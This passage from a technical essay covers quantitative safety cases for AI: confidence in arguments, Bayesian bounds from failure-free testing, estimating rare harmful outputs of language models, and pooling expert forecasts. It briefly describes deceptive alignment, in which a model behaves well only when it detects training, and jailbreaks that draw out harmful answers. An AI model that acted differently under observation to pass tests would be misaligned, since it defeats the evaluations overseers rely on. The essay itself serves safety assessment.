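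A safety case may have several subclaims for different reasons, and Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the rule accordingly:

- Subclaims may offer different kinds of evidence for the same conclusion. If they are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts. With 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.
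- Subclaims may each cover a different part of the risk. The assessor then takes a weighted average. If three parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall confidence is 90.5%.
- Subclaims may all be needed, like the stages of taking a dangerous model offline. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this example from Barrett and colleagues among the cases where the old calculation is still appropriate.

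The new method thus does not remove the 99.3% requirement for an argument in which every component has to hold. To avoid it, a developer would have to restructure the argument, for instance by adding independent evidence for its weakest claims, as Barrett and colleagues also suggest.

The treatment of side-claims is less convincing. In the testing example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessor is 90% confident that the two kinds of evidence are diverse and independent enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95%, and doubts about independence are no reason to trust the tests less. Elsewhere they give a safer rule for overlapping evidence, taking the larger of the two confidences, which would leave the assessor with at least 95%.

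In Assurance 2.0, all these calculations come last. Reviewers first check that each step of the argument follows and that the evidence is strong enough. They then search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim, or the inference to it, might fail. Only an argument that passes both stages gets a number. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that most other methods check the logic informally, so they rely partly on the numbers to decide whether the argument holds. The calculation is a poor test of that. If a developer has forgotten a whole class of attacks, for example, every claim in the safety case may deserve 99% confidence while the conclusion deserves very little.

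Bloomfield and Rushby also worry that relying on numbers can suppress judgement. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious doubts about the space shuttle's rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that left out much of the uncertainty. Words can also mislead, as when the planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore keep the numbers for limited purposes, such as deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering. A calculation may also reveal a problem that leads reviewers to re-examine the logic.

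For these purposes, the numbers only have to rank arguments correctly. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby said that the absolute values their earlier method gives for higher-level claims mean little and should be used only for comparison. Calculating an expected failure probability requires more than a ranking, because the result depends on how large the doubt is.

### Are pL and qH just guesses?

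For now, the values of pL and qH are mostly guesses. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) describe qH as "typically unknown" in the slides for *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*. The guesses also greatly affect the result. With a main claim of 1 in a billion, the result is 1 in 10 if pL is 90% and qH is 1, but about 1 in 90 million if pL is 99.9% and qH is 1 in 100,000.

AI makes qH especially hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues consider a case in which monitoring might miss a new type of cyberattack. Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, but nobody can say much about the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Uncertain Risks* (2022), a law review article, uses the collider case to argue that quantitative risk assessment breaks down when there are unknown unknowns. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety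 cases. Thirteen had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

But leaving out pL and qH doesn't avoid guessing. A safety case that reports only 1 in a billion treats the claim as certain, so it sets pL to 100%, which is harder to defend than 90% or 99%. In the slides for their 2024 paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this a fiction and suggest that it persists because it is simpler and because of commercial and political pressures. They also think people can accept "safe" as meaning a low probability of accidents but are uneasy about being unsure of that probability. They acknowledge that the fiction may have some social benefits, such as preventing some kinds of corruption in the approval process.

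Ord and colleagues use the formula in reverse, which requires less guessing. They work out which values would make a risk acceptable, then ask whether anyone could defend those values. For the Large Hadron Collider, suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues found it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a further argument. An AI developer could do the same calculation with its own limit, and reviewers could then focus on whether the required values are plausible.

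The other reply is to collect data. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong in each industry, which would inform pL, and how badly, which would inform qH. Aviation has suitable records, because regulators issue airworthiness directives when they find a dangerous flaw in an approved aircraft. Strigini has announced a report on them. A directive records that a flaw existed, but someone still has to estimate how much the flaw raised the probability of an accident. From past experience, Bishop and colleagues have the impression that false claims are usually "not very dangerously wrong", which would make a qH of 1 too pessimistic for most systems.

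Frontier AI has few past safety cases to count. If one claim in ten is false on average, there is still about a 35% chance that ten claims would all hold up, so a regulator who found such a record could hardly tell a pL of 90% from one of 99%. Records of individual assumptions may accumulate faster. In 2026, for example, AI developers discovered that some tests they had assumed were isolated from the outside world were not. An assessor whose safety case depends on such isolation now has a reason to lower pL.

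## What does a record without failures tell us?

Even without a history of past safety cases, a developer can run the system and count failures. Suppose the system completes n tasks without a failure. Assume for now that the tasks are independent and typical of real use, and that whoever checks the results never misses a failure. If the system fails each task with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ.

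The simplest estimate of p is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the record most probable. The record's probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, is largest when p is 0, so the estimate is 0.

To get a mean or a median, the assessor needs an uncertainty distribution from before the test, called a prior. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution after the test. The assessor multiplies the weight on each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A uniform prior gives equal weight to equally wide ranges between 0 and 1, so its posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The posterior also peaks at 0, but its mean is

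∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Jeffreys' prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1).

The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure probability p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Estimate after n safe tasks | Formula | For n = 1,000 |
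|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 |
| Most likely value, uniform prior | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, Jeffreys' prior | 0.5/(n + 1) | 1 in 2,002 |
| Median, uniform prior | about 0.7/n | about 1 in 1,400 |
| Mean, uniform prior | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 1,002 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | about 3/n | about 3 in 1,000 |

The most likely value is 0 after 1,000 safe tasks, but it would also be 0 after one safe task or a billion, so it doesn't reflect how much testing has taken place. A company that multiplied it by the cost of a failure would get a loss of zero for any system that has yet to fail. The most likely value also depends on the scale used for p. With the same uniform prior, the posterior density over the logarithm of p peaks at p = 1/(n + 1) after n safe tasks, so the same assessor could equally call 1 in 1,001 the most likely value.

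The 95% in the last row means that the system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test if its failure probability were above the bound (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). An assessor also needs a prior to say "I'm 95% sure that the failure probability is below 3 in 1,000". With the uniform prior, the bound is almost the same.

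But the uniform prior doesn't suit anyone who has a safety argument. It implies a 99% chance, before the first task, that the system's failure rate is above 1 in 100. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who force themselves to state a complete prior will probably add assumptions they can't justify. When there are few failures or none, the result is very sensitive to those assumptions.

### The worst prior that fits the assessor's claim

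The engineers of the invented AI service already have a prior, with a weight of 0.9 on 1 in 10 million and 0.1 on 1 in 100. The service now completes 1,000 tasks safely. A sound service would do this with a probability of 0.9999, and an unsound one with a probability of 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.000043. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9999 = 0.8999 for the sound service and 0.1 × 0.000043 = 0.0000043 for the unsound one. After rescaling, the chance that the argument is wrong has dropped from 10% to about 0.00048%. The new mean is

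0.0000001 + 0.0000048 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00000015

This is about 1.5 in 10 million, nearly 7,000 times lower than the mean before the test. But the result depends on the engineers' assumption that an unsound service would fail once in 100 tasks. At that rate, it would almost certainly have failed at least once in 1,000 tasks. The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. The last two columns give the expected number of failures per 10 million tasks.

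| Failure probability if the argument is wrong | Chance of passing 1,000 tasks | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | practically 0 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | 394 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 101 | 92 |

A bad case of 1 in 1,000 is less worrying than one of 1 in 100 before the test, but much more worrying after it. A cautious assessor would therefore want to know the result for the bad case that is most worrying after the test.

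Bishop and colleagues developed a method for this, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. It extends the worst-case bound for a single statement of confidence to systems with a record of safe operation. It considers all the priors that agree with the statement and finds the one that gives the highest mean probability of failure after updating on that record.

Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has two spikes, one at the claimed limit y and one at some higher value z that carries the doubt x. Before any testing, z is 1. A single safe task rules that out, because a system with z = 1 always fails. After a longer record of n safe tasks, the worst z is slightly more than 1/n above y. A much higher z would probably have led to a failure during testing, and a much lower one would add little to the expected probability of failure.

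For the invented service, the worst z is about 1.04 in 1,000. A service that bad would have a 35% chance of completing 1,000 tasks safely, so the doubt falls only from 10% to 3.8%. The mean is about 4 in 100,000, which is 0.038 × 0.00104 plus a negligible amount from the sound case. This is more than 250 times the mean for a bad case of exactly 1 in 100.

The equations lead to a handy approximation. After more than about ten safe tasks, the bound is roughly

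y + 0.4x/n

The doubt x dominated the bound before the test, but its contribution now shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of safe tasks. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 5 in 10,000. The bound is about 1 in 100 before the test and 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 safe demands.

However long the record gets, the bound never falls below y, because the worst prior puts no weight on anything lower. An assessor can remove this limit by assigning some probability to the system having no faults. If the assessor in the example thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the bound after 1,000 demands is 1.9 in 10,000. Such a belief would be hard to defend for a language model, though Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend it for a simple system with formal proofs of correctness.

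Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare the method with ordinary Bayesian inference from Beta distributions, the family that includes the uniform and Jeffreys' priors. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to give a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. They then keep only the weights that the uniform prior gives to failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between that and a second limit, and above the second limit. The worst prior with the same three weights requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands without a failure, depending on the second limit. So an assessor who picks the uniform prior for convenience skips roughly nine-tenths of this testing because of the prior's shape between the limits.

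A record may also be free of failures because the developer fixed a fault and restarted the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then doubles the required total to 9,229 demands. With the conservative priors, the total rises to between 52,000 and 63,000.

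### How much testing would be enough?

A developer relying on testing alone needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The invented service's claim of 1 in 10 million would need 30 million such tasks, or 30 years at a million tasks a year. Testing for the aviation requirement of 1 in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing for the limit of 1 in 10 million per year that Buhl and colleagues sketch for catastrophic AI events would take 30 million years.

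Researchers have known about this problem for decades. Bishop and colleagues cite two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and one by Butler and Finelli, for the view that some required levels are so demanding that no one could ever convincingly claim high confidence in meeting them. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible target of one fatality in 10 billion miles. Showing that cars meet it would take 30 billion miles without a fatality. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

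Prior confidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the engineers of the invented service are justified in their initial 90% confidence, about 400,000 safe tasks lower the conservative bound to 2 in 10 million. But the test can't justify that initial confidence, which has to come from other evidence and usually from expert judgement.

AI companies can build up a long record much faster than the makers of reactors and aircraft. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so 30 million tasks may take less than an hour. But someone has to check the results, and test sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of queries. A model that doesn't fail on any of 1,000 test queries could still have a failure probability of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3 million failures a day if it answers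 a billion queries a day.

### When the tests don't resemble deployment

So far we have assumed that the test tasks are typical of real use. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives several reasons why this may not hold for AI. Users may search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model misbehave, so inputs that were extremely rare in training become common. A model may also have learned a goal that fits the training situations but leads it to behave differently in new ones. The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training.

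A small doubt of this kind can outweigh a large amount of testing. Suppose the invented service's engineers think that if their argument is wrong, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the tests can't reveal the problem. The service would then pass every test and still fail once in 100 tasks in deployment. This possibility has a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and safe tests don't reduce it. After 1,000 safe tests, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 9,000. If the engineers trusted the tests completely, it would be 1.5 in 10 million.

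More tests without a failure would make the number worse, reaching about 3 in 10,000 after 10 million tasks. Even a sound service would have had a 63% chance of failing at least once by then, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests can't detect failures.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find the same pattern in a more general model. They drop the assumption that tests are independent and add a second unknown, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If that probability is close to 1, failures and successes both come in long runs. In the extreme case, a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

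In one of their examples, the assessors give a 5% probability to outcomes that cluster in this way and another 5% to outcomes that tend to alternate. As safe tests accumulate, their worst-case confidence that the system meets its target first rises almost as it would for independent tests, then falls towards zero. The fall comes from the doubt about clustering, since the doubt about alternating outcomes has no visible effect. Salako and Zhao mention that a run of successes can be misleading because the tests are too easy or the checker misses failures. Their preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults.

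### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Counting failures uses only the system's observed behavior. The developer of a language model can also look inside the model, change it and calculate how likely it is to produce a given text. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem of using such access to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling, which they call low probability estimation.

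They worked with three very small language models and eight artificial types of input, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model predicting one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4 billion random inputs of each type through each model. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With that few runs, random sampling would almost always miss the token and estimate its probability as 0.

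Two of their methods use importance sampling:

1. Change the input distribution so that inputs likely to trigger the event become more common.
2. Sample from the changed distribution and record which inputs trigger the event.
3. Count each hit in proportion to how much rarer the input was originally. An input that the change has made 1,000 times more common counts as a thousandth of a hit.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the original probability, but the search has to find at least one triggering input. The other two methods don't need one, because they extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The better of the two splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones.

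Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the recombination method. All four methods beat random sampling, though the simplest barely did. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, because a developer could filter out a dangerous token. The outputs that matter are long texts or sequences of actions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that for the rarest tokens the search for triggering inputs often fails, and importance sampling then returns 0, just like counting. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose a new method that breaks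 the rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. The best estimator depends on what the estimate is for. When both kinds of error count about equally, the new method beats the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly ties on the third. When underestimates count much more, the recombination method can do better because it tends to overestimate.

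Jones and colleagues study more realistic behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Each query has some probability of drawing out the behaviour, and they forecast the highest such probability among the queries in a large deployment. To do this, they fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, plotted on a suitably transformed scale, and extend the line. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line.

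They tested this on 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a lognormal-type curve to all the test queries. In most experiments, they measured how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation.

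*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make that estimate with less computation. It first shows that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models with up to about 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

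One method uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a given request. It collects answers from an unsafe version of the model, created by shifting the model's activations, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 random samples from the original model would usually include no harmful answers.

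Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but the highest estimate among its 25 rewordings was 19%. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence that a harmful answer is unlikely when a user asks for the same thing in other words. The lowest estimates are also the least certain, because they checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a probability of 1 in a million. The method needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful.

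The three approaches estimate different things. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of a defined output over a defined distribution of inputs. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one known request, and Jones and colleagues forecast the worst request in a larger sample from the same source. A developer could use any of these numbers as evidence for one claim in a safety case.

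None of these methods covers a one-off failure under untested conditions, such as an AI agent that sabotages a network the first time it gets the necessary access. Weighting a hit correctly in importance sampling over inputs requires knowing how common the input is in deployment, and nobody knows that for a situation that has never occurred. Sampling outputs avoids this problem but requires the request itself. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a trial release could help ensure this, but add that it wouldn't account for changes over time.

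Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for deceptive alignment. A tester could construct an input distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in deployment, then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour on that distribution. A result above zero would be a serious warning. But the size of the estimate would depend on how the tester spread the probability over the inputs, so it could not be used as the probability of failure in deployment.

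## Can experts be asked for the number, and can it be checked later?

When testing can't settle how likely a failure is, the developer has to ask experts, and a vague question will get answers that mix different statistics. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a warning from Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or a mode. Gneiting advises either naming the statistic wanted or telling forecasters beforehand how their answers will be scored.

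### Which numbers can a score reward?

A scoring function sets a penalty that depends on the forecast x and the outcome y. Forecasters who want a low average penalty will choose the x with the lowest expected penalty under their own uncertainty distribution. The choice of function therefore determines which number they should report:

- Squared error, (x − y)², rewards the mean. The expected penalty is (x − mean)² plus the variance of the distribution, and the forecaster can reduce only the first part.
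- Absolute error, |x − y|, rewards the median. Raising x by a small step adds that step to the penalty if the outcome lies below x and subtracts it if the outcome lies above, so the best x is where the two are equally likely.
- A lopsided version of absolute error rewards an upper bound. If each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs 19 times as much as each unit by which it falls short, the best forecast is the 95th percentile.

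Expected squared error is lowest at the mean if the distribution has a finite variance, and expected absolute error is lowest at the median if the distribution has a finite mean. A failure probability meets both conditions because it must lie between 0 and 1.

A bad forecaster can outscore a good one when the scoring rule doesn't match the number requested. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price with a long-run average of 1. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and always gave the true mean for the next day. Another said 0.05 every day. The first had a lower average penalty under squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the second had a slightly lower one under absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which was well below the mean because the price distribution was lopsided.

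The most likely value is harder to score. For a quantity with separate possible values, such as the number of failures, the penalty can be 0 for a correct forecast and 1 for any other. For a continuous quantity, the chance of an exact hit is zero, so every forecast has the same expected penalty under this rule. Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that no other scoring function works for continuous distributions in general. The proof relied on curves whose highest peak is so narrow that it contains almost none of the probability.

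Such curves are unusual in practice, but *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows that the problem remains even for continuous curves with a single peak. Two almost flat curves over the same range can have slight peaks at different points, one on the left and one on the right. A working score would have to give the left point the lower average penalty under the first curve, and the right point the lower average penalty under the second. As the curves get flatter, they approach the same flat distribution, so the two points must have the same average penalty over that range. Repeating the argument for every range shows that the penalty can't depend on the forecast.

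Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, also ruled out calculating the mode from a few other checkable quantities that forecasters report. The calculation does work if we assume the distribution has a particular shape, but the result is then only as good as that assumption. For a lognormal distribution, for example, the mode is the cube of the median divided by the square of the mean.

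### What can one event test?

We can observe whether a system fails, but not its probability of failure. If we record a failure as 1 and a success as 0, the expected value of the next outcome is the assessor's probability that the system fails on the next task. This equals the expected value of the assessor's uncertainty distribution over the failure probability, so scoring the assessor by squared error rewards them for reporting that value.

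Absolute error would be a poor choice here. If the chance of failure is 0.001, the expected penalty for a report of x is

0.001(1 − x) + 0.999x = 0.001 + 0.998x

which is lowest at x = 0. The assessor does best by reporting that the system can't fail, as with any failure chance below one half. A penalty of 1 for naming the wrong outcome has the same effect, since "no failure" is the most likely outcome.

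A single event can test only the mean of an uncertainty distribution. The engineers' distribution for the invented AI service has a mean of 0.00100009. An assessor who is certain that this is the probability gets the same score as the engineers whatever happens, even though their most likely values differ by a factor of ten thousand.

A longer run can distinguish the two assessments. The engineers would give a 10% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 tasks, and the other assessor would give 63%. This is also a yes-or-no event, and it tests the expected value of the chance that the run contains a failure.

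### Scoring rare events

Even the expected value is hard to check when failures are rare. Suppose 100 companies run one task each, and the right probability of failure for each task is 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10 million. About 90% of the time, nothing fails, so the second forecaster gets the better score. With 11,000 companies, the first forecaster would get the better score about 96% of the time.

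Changing the formula doesn't solve this. Gneiting reports a result by Savage that, under mild conditions, every scoring function that rewards the mean has the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Different choices of φ give squared error and the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. But as long as no failure occurs, no rule of this form gives the higher forecast a better score than the lower one. A forecaster who reports zero gets a perfect score until the first failure.

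Forecasts of extreme events depend on the shape of the tail, which raises a related difficulty. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that no scoring function can reward a correct report of certain tail properties, including the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the probability falls as values get larger.

A developer could instead ask the same experts about related events that happen more often, such as how many planted attacks the monitor will miss next month, or whether outside reviewers will find a serious flaw in the safety argument within two years. The second question is especially useful for the invented service, because nearly all of its expected failure probability comes from the 10% doubt about its argument. If 10% is right, a forecaster who says 10% will score better than one who says 1% about 82% of the time over just 30 safety cases.

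This tests only part of the calculation. An argument with a flaw that nobody finds counts as a success, and the score doesn't measure how often the system would fail if its argument were wrong. An expert who judges 10% risks well may still be poor at judging risks of 1 in a million. But a bad record on frequent events would be a good reason to distrust the expert's figure for rare ones.

### Low, most likely and high

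Experts often find it easier to give a low value, a most likely value and a high value than a whole distribution. The analyst then fits a curve to the answers and calculates its mean. The simplest curve is a triangle that rises from zero at the low value to a peak at the most likely value, then falls to zero at the high value. Its mean is the average of the three answers. PERT, a common variant from project planning, counts the most likely value four times in the average.

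Suppose an expert gives a low value of 1 in a billion, a most likely value of 1 in 10 million and a high value of 1 in 100.

| Fitted shape | Calculation | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (low + most likely + high)/3 | about 1 in 300 |
| PERT | (low + 4 × most likely + high)/6 | about 1 in 600 |
| Triangle over powers of ten | average of the failure probability over the curve | about 1 in 9,300 |

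In the first two rows, the mean depends almost entirely on the high value. The ordinary triangle also misrepresents the expert's view, because it puts 81% of the weight on failure probabilities above 1 in 1,000. A triangle drawn over powers of ten puts only 3% there, which is probably closer to what someone whose best guess is 1 in 10 million believes.

The third row depends heavily on what the expert meant by "high", which the calculation treats as a maximum of 1 in 100. If the expert meant a 5% chance of exceeding 1 in 100, the triangle has to extend to about 1 in 2, and the mean rises from 1 in 9,300 to about 1 in 300. A request for "a range" is ambiguous too. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) distinguishes equal-tailed, shortest and modal intervals, which generally differ when a distribution is lopsided. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids this ambiguity, and each can be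 scored against an observable quantity, such as the number of attacks a monitor misses.

For a safety case, it may be better to ask experts how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how often the system would fail if it is, than to ask them for a full probability distribution. They then have to think about the part of the distribution that matters most for the mean.

### Ten experts and one dissenter

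Suppose nine experts put the failure probability at 1 in a million and a tenth expert puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million and the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean of odds is about 2.5 in a million. To calculate it, we convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability.

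The arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the person pooling the answers thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right. If nine experts answer 0.000001 and one answers 0.01, the chance of failure is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, the same kind of sum as the expected value for a single assessor. But one carelessly high answer can dominate the result, because the mean of ten answers is always at least a tenth of the highest, however low the others are.

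The median protects against careless answers. If the dissenter had misread the question and written 99%, the median would still be 1 in a million. But it would also stay there if four of the ten experts said 1 in 100, and four experts are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

The geometric mean of odds takes some account of every answer and treats failure and success symmetrically. If all the experts see the same new evidence and agree on its strength, Bayes' theorem multiplies each expert's odds by the same factor, and the pooled odds change by that factor too. Pooling before or after the evidence arrives therefore gives the same result, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean. In a comment on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), Jaime Sevilla argues that the geometric mean of odds has also performed best at predicting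 complex events, under both squared error and the logarithmic score. That record is less reassuring for failures at 1 in a million, because scores are a poor test of forecasts for events that rare.

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Sevilla replies that anyone who gives zero isn't taking the question seriously and can be ignored. He suggests limiting the influence of other extreme answers by clipping them, for example at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

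These methods amount to different judgements about the dissenter. We would get 2.5 in a million by giving the dissenter about a 1 in 6,600 chance of being right and otherwise believing the majority. That may be reasonable if the dissenter has misunderstood the system, but hardly if they have found a flaw in the safety argument. So whoever pools the answers should first find out why the experts disagree. This would also apply to the 12-expert trial, where three doubters were left out of the published failure probability.

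For a safety case, the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates seems the better default once obvious mistakes are removed. A reviewer who wants a lower figure should have to explain why the dissenting expert is almost certainly wrong.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average changed the headline figure in *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that Bates first posted under the pseudonym Froolow. Bates estimated the chance that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. He adapted a model by Joseph Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen, such as alignment proving hard and the AI gaining enough power. Forty-two readers of three online forums gave a probability for each step, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

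Bates then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. For each of 5,000 simulated cases, it picks one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplies the six answers. The geometric mean of odds over the 5,000 results was 1.6%, which became the headline. Bates and commenters also calculated other summaries from the same survey:

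| How the answers were combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | about 17.3% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |
| Mix respondents at random, multiply, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Mix respondents at random, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

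Critics objected to the choice of average. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant here and said the headline figure should have been 9.7%. The essay's distribution supports him. It gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk exceeds 35%, and these worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. If the distribution describes our uncertainty about which world we live in, the overall probability can't be as low as 1.6%.

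The comparison with aliens also fails here, because the mean of a distribution over an event's probability is itself the probability of that event, whereas the expected number of alien civilisations is not the probability of finding any. That number can be huge even though there are probably none, because a few possible universes contain billions.

Sevilla defended the geometric mean for pooling people's forecasts and thought the "core problem" was the assumption that the answers to the six questions were independent. Mixing answers from different people ignores how each person's answers are related. Suppose one person gives 90% at every step and another gives 30%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives overall probabilities of 53% and 0.07%, with an arithmetic mean of about 27%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean drops to 0.6 to the power of six, or about 5%, although neither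 person's answers have changed. Sevilla would have calculated each person's overall probability first and then pooled these by geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3% in the table.

A few low answers also lowered the geometric mean considerably. It rose to around 7% when Bates removed outliers at a reader's suggestion. Bates had already changed answers of exactly 0% or 100% to 1% and 99%, because they would have made the odds impossible to use. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

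Bates accepted that independence was the essay's weakest assumption but argued that the distribution mattered more than any average, because the best strategy differs between low-risk and high-risk worlds. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest run by the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Schukraft noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

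Later work has continued to question models that treat catastrophe as a chain of steps. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a different model, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which several layers of protection must all fail before disaster occurs. Grossi argues that if we have no idea how likely each layer is to fail, disaster is more likely than a first calculation suggests, because the layers are related.

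## When does an expected value mislead?

The expected value alone can mislead a company that launches an AI service, because the company will run the service for many tasks, can often test it first, and may know very little about how it would behave if the safety argument were wrong. The expected value is harder to argue against for a single decision that can't wait for more information. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that consistent assessors must base such a decision on the expected value (the mean) rather than the median, which some people had suggested.

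### The mean can rest on the least known input

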